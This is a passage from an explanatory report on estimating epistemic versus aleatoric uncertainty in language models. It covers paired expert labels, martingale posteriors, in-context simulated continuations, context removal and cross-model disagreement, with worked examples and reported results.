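The epistemic part is the variance of the true probability q within the group, which equals the average of q² minus the square of the average of q. It is also the grouping loss, for which single labels gave only a lower bound. Most of this model's uncertainty comes from treating clear "yes" and clear "no" questions alike.

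The figure of 0.20 is an estimate for the whole group, not for any particular question. The model's prediction of 0.5 may be exactly right for some of the questions that divided the experts, but those questions get the same estimate as the rest. Splitting the group by topic would give more specific estimates, because the variance within each topic would measure what remains unknown to someone who knows both the model's prediction and the topic.

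The calculation above assumes that the stated probability is right on average. If it might not be, a formula used in *Experts Don't Cheat* gives the whole excess risk. For a stated probability s and two labels y₁ and y₂, each 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", the expected value of

(y₁ − s)(y₂ − s)

is (q − s)², because the errors in two independent labels cancel on average. If the model had stated 0.6 for the 200 questions above, the products would average 0.21. This consists of the variance of 0.20 and a calibration error of 0.01.

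Averaging the variance within each pair gives only half the correct value of 0.05. The 20 divided pairs would contribute 0.25 each and the others nothing, for an average of 0.025, and the missing half would count as epistemic uncertainty. The K/(K − 1) correction that Lahlou and colleagues apply to repeated outcomes restores the correct value. Ahdritz and colleagues average snapshot entropies without a correction in their worked X-ray example, where they assume a large k. Their separate method for recovering the averages of q and q² avoids the error.

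Two hundred pairs give a fairly precise result here. The disagreement rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the aleatoric estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.01. Their general theorem requires about 74,000 pairs in each group to keep the error in the aleatoric estimate below 0.025 with 95% confidence, because it covers the full distribution of pairs. If the user needs only the disagreement rate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires only about 740 pairs.

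### Training a model to predict pairs

Counting produces one estimate per group, but in *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson and colleagues train a model to produce one for each input. They compare the model to a student who can look at someone else's answer during an exam. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so any benefit from looking shows that the student didn't know it.

The model learns from questions with two independent expert answers. It predicts one expert's answer, then sees that answer and predicts the other expert's. If the model already knows p*, seeing an answer should not change its prediction, because the experts answered independently. If the model cannot tell which kind of question it is facing, the answer is a clue. For an answer y, the epistemic variance is

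p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the ambiguous scans, the probability of "cast" stays at 0.5 after the model is shown a doctor's recommendation for a cast, so the variance is 0.5 × 0 = 0. For the mixed scans, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the example with 200 questions, a "yes" from one expert raises the probability that the other says "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the same as the result from counting.

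Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if its predictions of pairs of answers to the same question are calibrated. A second-order calibrated model correctly reports the average, variance and covariance of the true probabilities across inputs it cannot distinguish. Ahdritz and colleagues later extended this idea from pairs to larger sets of answers, called snapshots.

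The model has to learn from pairs of answers because single answers don't determine how its prediction should change after it sees an expert's answer. The ambiguous and mixed groups produce the same single labels, so training on those labels doesn't teach the model to respond differently in the two cases. An ordinary language model shown an earlier answer might repeat it because repetition is common in text. When a model trains on real pairs, its loss increases if seeing an answer changes its prediction too much or too little.

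The variance also gives a margin of error for the model's probabilities. If a calibrated pair predictor gives a group of coins a 50% chance of heads with variance V, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of 0.5. This bound is weak, since a margin of 0.1 requires a variance of 0.0005 or less, and the variance of 0.20 from the example gives a margin of 2, which doesn't rule out any probability between 0 and 1.

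#### Detecting answers that no expert would give

When many answers are possible, the probability of any particular wording is low even if the model knows the subject. Johnson and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

confidence = p(y) / p(y again, after seeing y)

When an answer has a low probability because it has many valid wordings, the numerator and denominator both shrink, and the effect cancels. If the pair predictor is calibrated, the chance that p* gives the answer zero probability is, on average, at most 1 minus the confidence. In the example with 200 questions, the confidence in "yes" is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so at most 44% of those questions can be ones to which no expert would answer "yes".

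They tested the ratio on a 19-million-parameter language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. It had learned that digit 236 is eight. The probability of the sentence "That's eight" was 5.7% before the model was given that sentence as an expert's answer and 5.5% afterwards, so the confidence, which is the ratio of the first probability to the second, was about 1. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the probability of "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, a confidence of 0.25.

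The researchers then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements usually stayed within the bound. At a given rate of false statements, filtering by this ratio let through at least as many responses in total as several common filters, including one that groups answers by meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few garbled sentences it reached several thousand. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting any answer whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

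### Results with human annotators

Both research groups tested their methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by at least 50 people. With so many labels per image, the researchers could approximate p* with the observed label frequencies.

Johnson and colleagues compared each method's predicted variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over the classes. They also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels of the images.

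| Method | Predicted variance, original task | Actual squared error, original task | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair predictor | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but the disagreement among its members did not change. The pair predictor's uncertainty estimate rose with its error. Both were 94.9% accurate on the original task. These results are strong evidence that pairs contain information that an ensemble lacks, at least when the test images resemble the training images. In a simpler simulation, the pair predictor was overconfident about inputs outside the range of its training data.

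Ahdritz and colleagues trained a single classifier on ordinary labels and applied their procedure afterwards. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and the other half for testing. The average error in the aleatoric estimate, measured as Shannon entropy, fell steadily with the number of labels per image:

| Method | Error in the aleatoric estimate |
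|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| 2 labels per image | 0.307 |
| 5 labels per image | 0.158 |
| 10 labels per image | 0.088 |
| 50 labels per image | 0.026 |

With two labels, the procedure did no better than an ensemble that used no repeated labels. Pairs are sufficient for Brier entropy with the correct estimator, but this experiment averaged the Shannon entropies of the snapshots, and that average is too low when snapshots are small. The result for 50 labels also looks better than it should, because the reference distributions came from little more than 50 labels per image.

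FER+ is a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown. With four labels per image, this procedure had an error of 0.139 on FER+, compared with 0.355 for training a model directly on snapshots. The two methods grouped the images differently, so the comparison is not exact. The result is still encouraging for black-box users, who can apply the procedure but cannot retrain the model.

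### When a second answer is unavailable or misleading

Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so nobody can observe a second, independent outcome for the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that no method can avoid it if the predictor cannot distinguish the cases in a group.

A user could instead pair two patients who have the same written description, but this changes what the calculation measures, because the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the two answers have in common. If only one patient has an undetected allergy, the patients' outcomes may differ, and that difference counts as aleatoric. If two doctors examined the same patient and both found the allergy, their agreement would make the model's uncertainty epistemic.

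Johnson and colleagues use this fact in a simulated task called Frozen Lake. A model learns routes from experts who always know which part of the lake is unsafe, but it sees the unsafe patch only half the time. Each training pair contains two expert routes for the same unsafe patch. When the patch is hidden, seeing one safe crossing makes a similar crossing more probable, so the ratio flags such crossings as uncertain. The model then rejects them and goes around the lake. If each pair had combined routes for two different patches, the same uncertainty would have looked aleatoric.

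Expert labels also need to be independent. Suppose doctors are evenly divided on every scan, but the second doctor sees the first one's label and copies it 40% of the time. The disagreement rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the aleatoric estimate drops from 0.25 to 0.15, and the missing 0.10 is wrongly counted as epistemic uncertainty. Careless mistakes raise the aleatoric estimate instead. If every question had one clear answer and each expert independently made a mistake about 5% of the time, they would disagree on about 10% of questions. That would account for the entire aleatoric estimate in the example with 200 questions.

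Experts can also share an error without copying each other. If they all learned the same outdated guideline, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a model that gives the right one will appear ignorant. More labels from the same experts will not reveal the error. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models similar experts as affected by the same random influences. Its experiments include 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images, and in synthetic data its algorithm recovered the groups of similar experts. Knowing such groups could help a user avoid pairing experts who tend to make the same mistakes, but knowing them would not reveal an error common to the whole profession.

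Cost also limits this method, since ten confidence levels with 200 pairs each take 4,000 expert answers. Larger snapshots and longer lists of possible answers require more, because there are more combinations to estimate. Ignoring order, ten possible answers give 55 different pairs but 2,002 different sets of five labels. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open when it is better to buy more labels per question than to label more questions.

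For open-ended questions, a user can keep the count manageable by reducing each expert's answer to a yes-or-no label. The label can record either whether the expert's own answer belongs to the same semantic class as the model's or whether the expert accepts the model's answer. These labels can differ for the question about type 2 diabetes, since two experts may both accept metformin although only one would have named it. The choice of label determines which p* the user estimates.

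### Samples from the model are not labels

Asking the language model the same question twice would be much cheaper, but both samples would come from p, not from p*. If the model answers "yes" half the time to each of the 200 questions, about 100 pairs of samples will disagree, and the calculation will give an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.25 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero, whatever the experts would have answered. Having the model generate longer sequences of answers helps only under additional assumptions about how its predictions relate to one another.

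Repeated samples from a model are valid labels when the aim is to predict that model's answers. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The developers can sample as many answers to each question from the large model as their budget allows. The epistemic uncertainty then measures how far the small model is from reproducing the large model's answers, including the wrong ones.

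## Simulating the data the model has not seen

Sampling a language model's answers independently shows how much they vary but not why. If the model instead writes several answers in one response, each can depend on the ones before it, so the sequence can show more. The missing-data view explains what such a sequence measures. On this view, a quantity is uncertain because some observations that would settle it are missing, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those observations.

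### Filling in the missing observations

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) turn this view into a statistical method in *Martingale posterior distributions*. Suppose doctors will treat 100 patients in a trial and want to know what share recover. Once they have all 100 outcomes, they can count. After 50 patients, the share is uncertain only because 50 outcomes are missing. If the doctors knew the probability of each possible set of missing outcomes, they could calculate the probability of each final share. The same reasoning applies if they want the recovery rate for all future patients, except that the missing outcomes go on indefinitely.

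Bayesian statisticians usually start from the unknown rate and use the data to turn a prior distribution over its values into a posterior. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 connects the two approaches. Instead of drawing a value of the rate directly from the posterior, a statistician can draw the next patient's outcome from the current prediction, update the prediction as if that outcome were real, and repeat these steps until the estimated rate settles. Over many such simulations, the settled values follow the same distribution as direct draws from the posterior, provided that unlimited data would reveal the rate. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore the same as uncertainty about the unseen patients' outcomes.

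Fong and colleagues go further and drop the prior. Their method, predictive resampling, needs only a rule that turns the cases seen so far into a prediction for the next one:

1. Start from the n observed cases and the prediction they give for the next case.
2. Draw a simulated case from that prediction.
3. Add it to the data as if it were real, and update the prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the dataset is very long, or as large as the actual population.
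5. Compute the quantity of interest on the observed and simulated cases together.
6. Return to the original n cases and repeat the whole procedure many times.

The values from step 5 form the martingale posterior, and their spread is the epistemic uncertainty. The predictions have to form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

The update in step 3 is essential. In the simplest version of the method, the observed cases are balls in an urn. The statistician draws a ball, puts it back with a copy and draws again, so early draws influence later ones and each run settles on a different mixture. Without the copies, every long run would reproduce the original mixture and the spread between runs would be zero. Separate samples from a language model lack this update because the model gives each answer without seeing its earlier ones.

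#### A worked example

Fong and colleagues illustrate the method with measurements that follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. They generated ten measurements using a true mean of 2. The posterior for the mean then has a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11, and the prediction for the next measurement has a variance of 12/11:

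total = aleatoric + epistemic

12/11 = 1 + 1/11

Total uncertainty here is the variance of the prediction, which equals its expected squared loss if the assumptions are correct. More data would remove the 1/11 but not the 1, because individual measurements would still vary even if the mean were known.

Predictive resampling recovers the 1/11 without using the posterior variance directly. The first simulated measurement has a variance of 12/11 and moves the estimated mean one-twelfth of the way toward the measured value, so it adds (12/11)/144, or 1/132, to the variance of the estimate. Each later measurement adds less. After 1,000 simulated measurements, the number Fong and colleagues used, the total is 1/11 − 1/1011, about 99% of 1/11.

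The true mean of 2 is 0.16 from the prediction, so the actual excess risk under squared loss is 0.026. The estimate of 1/11, or 0.091, is the average excess risk over all the true means possible under the model.

### Why a sequence reveals more than one prediction

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that we can identify epistemic uncertainty from samples of whole sequences but not from samples of a single next case. For example, two forecasters might predict whether patients will recover. Each describes the unknown recovery rate with a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b act like counts of earlier recoveries and failures. Each forecaster predicts a recovery with probability a/(a + b), then adds 1 to a after a recovery or to b after a failure.

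| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the first patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for the second patient if the first recovers | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.167 | 0.248 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters first predict a probability of 0.5, but after one recovery the Beta(1,1) forecaster raises it by 0.167 and the Beta(50,50) forecaster by only 0.005. As with pairs of expert labels, the epistemic variance is the first probability times its increase, which gives 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.083 for Beta(1,1) and 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.002 for Beta(50,50).

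However, experts' answers carry information about the world, while both outcomes here come from the forecaster's own predictions. If the true recovery rate is 0.9, both forecasters have an excess risk of (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. The Beta(1,1) forecaster's estimate of 0.083 is about half of that, and the Beta(50,50) forecaster's estimate is less than a fiftieth. A simulated sequence measures how far the forecaster's predictions would move with more data, given the data so far and the forecaster's own beliefs. Because the sequence is generated from those predictions alone, it cannot show how far they are from the truth.

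### Sampling continuations from a language model

A language model can supply the predictions because it learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of observed cases, the model can write further cases in the same format, and each new one becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The procedure for a black-box user is:

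1. Write the observed cases in the prompt, for example one patient per line.
2. Have the model continue the list with a fixed number of cases.
3. Compute the quantity of interest on the completed list.
4. Repeat from the original prompt many times and measure the spread of the results.

Falck and colleagues imagine a company that compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in a trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has a language model simulate the remaining 50 patients many times and uses the completed trials to decide whether to stop. If the simulations are sound and nearly all the completed trials favour the same drug, the missing patients are unlikely to change the result.

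Short continuations can distort the spread. Suppose seven of ten patients recovered and the model behaves like the Beta(1,1) forecaster. It predicts a recovery with probability 0.667, and its epistemic variance is 0.017. If each continuation adds five patients, the share of recoveries among those five has a variance of 0.058, because five outcomes would vary by chance even if the recovery rate were known. The share among all fifteen patients has a variance of only 0.006, because the first ten outcomes are the same in every continuation.

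A user can avoid both errors by estimating the covariance between two simulated patients' outcomes. In this example, both patients recover in 46.2% of continuations, while two independent patients with the same recovery rate would both recover in 44.4%. The difference, 0.017 before rounding, is the correct epistemic variance. With 1,000 continuations, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.007, so it helps to average over all ten pairs among the five simulated patients.

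### The martingale property

All of this assumes that simulated cases do not change the model's predictions on average, since they contain no new information about the world. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. The Beta(1,1) forecaster has this property. After seven recoveries in ten patients, it predicts a recovery with probability 0.667. A simulated recovery raises the prediction to 0.692 and a simulated failure lowers it to 0.615. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667.

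Suppose a language model instead moved to 0.75 after a simulated recovery and 0.60 after a failure. The average would be 0.70, so the model's estimated chance of recovery would have risen just because its own output was added to the context. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". Over a long continuation, such shifts can add up, and the final values then reflect this drift as well as the uncertainty.

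The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability, which requires that the order of the cases not matter. Satisfying the martingale property is only a minimum requirement. A model that ignored the simulated cases and predicted 0.667 every time would satisfy it, yet the method would estimate zero epistemic uncertainty after only ten patients.

#### Tests on the models of 2023

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used artificial data so they could compare the models with a Bayesian forecaster. They checked whether the average simulated value changed along the sequence, and whether there was a change in how values at different positions vary together. A model failed a check if its result fell outside the range that the Bayesian forecaster produced in 95% of simulations.

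| Data | Observed cases | Simulated cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes with a rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same outcomes | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patient records in words, with a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

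In the written records, 30% of simulated patients without the symptom had the disease, compared with 70% of those with it. GPT-3.5 passed the normal-distribution test shown in the table, but in other settings its predictions differed from the Bayesian forecaster's.

Any imperfect simulator should fail more often in longer sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore treated the short sequences as the fairer test. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on yes-or-no outcomes.

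Their last test examined whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as the prompt includes more cases. For a Bayesian forecaster, the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt included few cases. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded from the three sets of tests that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

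Uncertainty about a model's parameters can behave differently. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained small transformers to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt, then measured disagreement among several plausible settings of the parameters. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, accuracy rose steadily, but this disagreement first increased and then fell. Random errors in the examples raised both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These estimates reflect uncertainty about the network's parameters, whereas a simulated continuation reflects uncertainty about the rule or population behind the examples.

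### Replies and tests on newer models

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since their predictions depend on the order of the examples. They argue that the size of this violation matters more than its existence, and measure it by how much the model's log loss exceeds that of a Bayesian forecaster. On average, this excess equals the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, summed over the sequence.

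Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, predicted the next symbol after a list of 256 random symbols. With two possible symbols, the divergence from the Bayesian prediction was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These divergences matter little to someone who only wants good predictions.

These results are less reassuring for measuring epistemic uncertainty. After 256 yes-or-no observations, the Bayesian forecaster's epistemic uncertainty about the next one is only about 0.003 bits, so an error of 0.011 bits is several times as large. Averaging the predictions over different orders of the same observations reduced the errors to 0.002 and 0.001 bits. After only four observations, the smaller model's averaged error was 0.011 bits, while the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.1 bits. The simulations should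 therefore be most informative when the prompt contains few cases, provided the user shuffles them and averages the results.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with biased coins in which models often started with a biased expectation but updated it in a broadly Bayesian way. Most deviations therefore came from the starting point, not the updating. This initial bias matters most when the prompt contains few cases, and it carries over into the simulated cases.

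#### Repeated answers to one question

People don't usually ask language models about lists of patients or coin flips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told a model to answer the same question many times in a row, one letter per line, so that all its earlier answers stayed in its context.

In principle, such sequences could distinguish the two diabetes questions at the start of this report. A coherent forecaster who knows that only one hormone is right, but not which, would give one answer and then repeat it. About 60% of the sequences would contain only "insulin" and the rest only "glucagon", and this difference between sequences would reflect epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster who knows that several drugs suit type 2 diabetes would mix them in every sequence, so the long sequences would all look alike.

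Kim and colleagues tested whether the predictions were stable, but not whether the predictions separated questions in this way. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. They describe this levelling off as necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Including five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also did so, but this requires access to the parameters. Both remedies also worked on OLMo-3-7B.

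Asking a model for repeated answers can change its behaviour. Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 78% when the researchers asked each question directly to 50% when they used the repeated answers. Adding five sampled answers to the prompt restored it to 78%. The prompt also contained an example output with a mixture of letters. Kim and colleagues regard this example as a guide to formatting, but it could also encourage a model to vary its answers when only one is right.

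Greater stability did not reliably bring confidence closer to accuracy. With five sampled answers, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.13 on a small version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but increased it from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct. A model that was sure of "glucagon" would repeat it in every sequence, and the method would measure no uncertainty of either kind.

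Kim et al. and Chlon et al. both tested open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their results are more relevant than those for GPT-3.5, but they do not show whether the much larger commercial models of late 2026 have the martingale property. A user can check a commercial model by sampling continuations and comparing the average simulated value at early and late positions.

### Choosing the most informative question

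Simulated answers can help a system decide what to ask a person next. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tutor who wants to know a new student's abilities. No one can observe the abilities directly, but a tutor who had seen the student's answers to every possible question would have nothing left to learn about them. The paper therefore defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the answers the student has not yet given.

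The method scores a possible question by its expected information gain. The system calculates the entropy of its predictions for a set of target questions. It then simulates the student's answers to the possible question, adds each answer to the prompt and calculates the entropy again. The expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy.

For example, the two Beta forecasters both start with a prediction of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. After one observed outcome, the Beta(1,1) forecaster's prediction for the next patient is 0.667 or 0.333. Either prediction has an entropy of 0.637 nats, so the expected gain is 0.057 nats (calculated from the unrounded entropies). For the Beta(50,50) forecaster, the expected gain is only 0.00005 nats. A system that chose questions by total entropy would rank the two forecasters' questions equally, although one more observation would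 give the second forecaster almost no information.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on earlier people's or objects' answers, in random order so that the model would not rely on the sequence. They used three datasets:

- answers from students to 938 mathematics questions
- answers from survey respondents to 1,498 political questions
- a game of Twenty Questions, with 800 objects and 1,200 questions about each, answered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet

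In each of 10,000 trials, the system chose from 20 questions and then predicted the answers to five others. It predicted them more accurately than a system that chose questions similar to the targets. Its advantage over choosing questions at random was greatest when fewer than 30% of the population shared the target answer. The percentage improvement on these answers was more than ten times the improvement on all answers for the students and the game, and five times for the survey.

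The fine-tuning was essential. On unusual answers in Twenty Questions, choosing questions by expected information gain made the original Llama model almost 15% less accurate than choosing them at random, evidently because its simulated answers poorly predicted what it would learn from real ones. After fine-tuning, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on people and objects it had not seen. Training on real answer histories produced this match by giving the model information that simulation alone cannot supply. A black-box user would need similar histories and a model that allows fine-tuning.

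### Adding one invented example

Long simulations are expensive and can drift. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, replace them with a single invented example and settle for a bound on the epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty in their method is the entropy of the prediction, or its variance for numerical outcomes. For a prompt of labelled examples and a new input, the procedure is as follows:

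1. Calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for the new input.
2. Invent another input, for example by rephrasing the new one, and obtain the model's predicted answers to it.
3. Add the invented input to the prompt with each possible answer in turn, and calculate the entropy of the prediction for the new input again.
4. Average these entropies, weighting each by the probability of the answer that the prompt contained.
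5. Try several invented inputs and keep the lowest average.

The lowest average entropy is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty. For a Bayesian forecaster, an extra example can reduce entropy on average only by removing epistemic uncertainty, so the average never falls below the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting the lowest average from the original entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

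For the Beta(1,1) forecaster, one invented patient gives an upper bound of 0.637 on aleatoric uncertainty and a lower bound of 0.057 on epistemic uncertainty. The exact values are 0.500 and 0.193, so the lower bound from one invented patient is less than a third of the epistemic uncertainty. The bound may still rank inputs usefully if it is a similar fraction of the epistemic uncertainty for each input.

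Because a language model is not exactly Bayesian, Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples and average the predictions. They also discard any invented input that changes the average prediction too much, which directly checks for violations of the martingale property. They acknowledge that passing this check does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour. Their classification experiments read probabilities from the model, but a user who sees only text would have to estimate them.

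A game with five buttons tested whether the epistemic part is more useful than total uncertainty. Each button pays out with a fixed, unknown probability, which is 0.2 higher for one button than for the others. The player has to balance trying uncertain buttons against pressing the one that seems best. Total variance is a poor guide because a button's payouts can be unpredictable even after the player has learned its probability.

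The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and measured the average payout lost per press in the worst 30% of runs. When the best button paid out 80% of the time, the loss was 0.199 with total variance and 0.092 with the epistemic estimate. In the version with payout rates of 60% and 40%, it was 0.196 and 0.147. Over all runs, the average loss was sometimes higher with the epistemic estimate. In one setting, it was 0.068, compared with 0.035 with total variance.

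The results for recognising unfamiliar questions were weaker. The prompt contained 15 yes-or-no questions from one dataset, and the method had to tell new questions from that dataset apart from questions from another. The epistemic estimate did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairs of datasets tested. But in three of the six it scored below 50%, the level of chance, which means it tended to rate the unfamiliar questions as less uncertain than the familiar ones.

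Jayasekera and colleagues also tried a version of the martingale posterior. They fitted simple statistical models to the cases the language model simulated, and found that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depended heavily on which statistical model they fitted. The resulting total uncertainty also differed from the entropy of the language model's own predictions. This problem is less serious for a quantity a user can count directly, such as a recovery rate, than for a relationship between several variables.

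### Removing information on purpose

If epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, taking information away should increase it. Van Buuren (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* by shortening the passages a model needed to answer questions. The idea comes from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing values several times and treats the variation between the results as uncertainty due to the missing data.

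The test used 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question appears in an accompanying passage. At each of five levels of information, from the full passage to none, van Buuren drew ten separate answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and calculated their entropy. The method compares total uncertainty, measured as entropy, with and without the information. It does not split uncertainty at any single level, because the answers do not form a sequence.

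Entropy rose steadily as the passage became shorter, and it was about 80% lower with the full passage than with no passage. The most common answer's share of the samples changed less. Among 148 questions for which the passage was clearly decisive, accuracy fell to 5% without it, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples on average.

The average does not show how often the model was wrong despite low entropy. For 41 of the 400 questions (10.2%), the model was always right with the full passage and consistently wrong without it, with entropy close to zero. For another 54, it was always right with or without the passage. So when the model was always right with the passage and consistent without it, its answer without the passage was wrong for 43% of questions (41 of 95). This share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary factual questions, because SQuAD questions depend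 on their passages.

Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions rather than ignorance. One question asks what "AFC" stands for. The expected answer is "American Football Conference" because the passage is about American football, but without the passage the model usually answered "Asian Football Confederation". That answer is also valid when nothing specifies which AFC is meant. The near-zero entropy is still misleading here, since the question has at least two valid answers and the model usually gave the same one.

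## Comparing the model's answers with those of other models

A model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer looks certain however many samples a user draws. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model, and in four of them all three additional samples supported the wrong answer. Another language model might give a different answer, which would be a sign that the first answer may be wrong.

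*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from conflicts between different models' answers. The method needs only written answers, so it works with black-box access.

### Similarity within and between models

The method starts from a score s for how similar two answers are in meaning, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. Let r and r′ be two separate answers from the tested model, and q an answer from a comparison model. Then

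aleatoric term = 1 − average of s(r, r′)

total = 1 − average of s(r, q)

epistemic term = total − aleatoric term

In this method, total uncertainty is the expected loss when other models' answers are used in place of the correct ones, averaged over all the comparison models if there are several. The method compares one chosen model with the rest, whereas the mutual information decomposition measures disagreement within a whole ensemble.

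The aleatoric term measures the spread of the tested model's own answers. Like semantic entropy, it depends only on p, so it can be high even when a question has one right answer.

A few cases with two possible answers, A and B, show how the terms behave. The similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

| Tested model | Comparison model | Aleatoric term | Total | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
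| Always A | Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 60%, B 40% | Always A | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Always A | A 60%, B 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A 50%, B 50% | Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The method was designed for the case in the first row. Both models are confident, so neither model's answers vary, but the two disagree, which makes the epistemic term as high as possible.

In the second row, two answers from the tested model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the aleatoric term is 0.48. The tested model's answer matches the comparison model's 60% of the time, so the total is 0.40 and the epistemic term is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08. Unlike excess risk, the epistemic term can be negative, because it is calculated by subtracting the spread of the tested model's answers rather than the unavoidable uncertainty in the truth. If A is "insulin" and B is "glucagon", the epistemic term is negative even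 though all of the tested model's uncertainty is epistemic.

Swapping the two models changes the term from −0.08 to 0.40. Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as a one-sided discrepancy, and adding the two directions gives a symmetric distance. Here the sum is 0.32, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the models' probabilities (0.4² + 0.4²). An epistemic term of zero implies that two models have the same answer distribution only if both are equally consistent. In the last row, the models differ in consistency, and the term is zero even though their answer distributions clearly differ.

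### Choosing comparison models and drawing samples

The derivation begins with an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution p*. Since nobody has such a model, Hamidieh and colleagues assume that the comparison models' answers, pooled together, follow p*. They set three conditions that make this more plausible:

- The models should cover the range of plausible answers.
- They should differ in substance, because slightly altered copies of one model would repeat its errors.
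- Each model's weight should reflect its credibility, so equal weights suit only models of similar accuracy.

They try to meet these conditions with models of similar size from different developers. This does not guarantee that the pooled answers match p*.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Ask the tested model and every comparison model the same question, and draw n answers from each.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
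3. Average the similarities among the tested model's own answers to get the aleatoric term.
4. Average the similarities between its answers and those of the other models to get the total, then subtract the aleatoric term.

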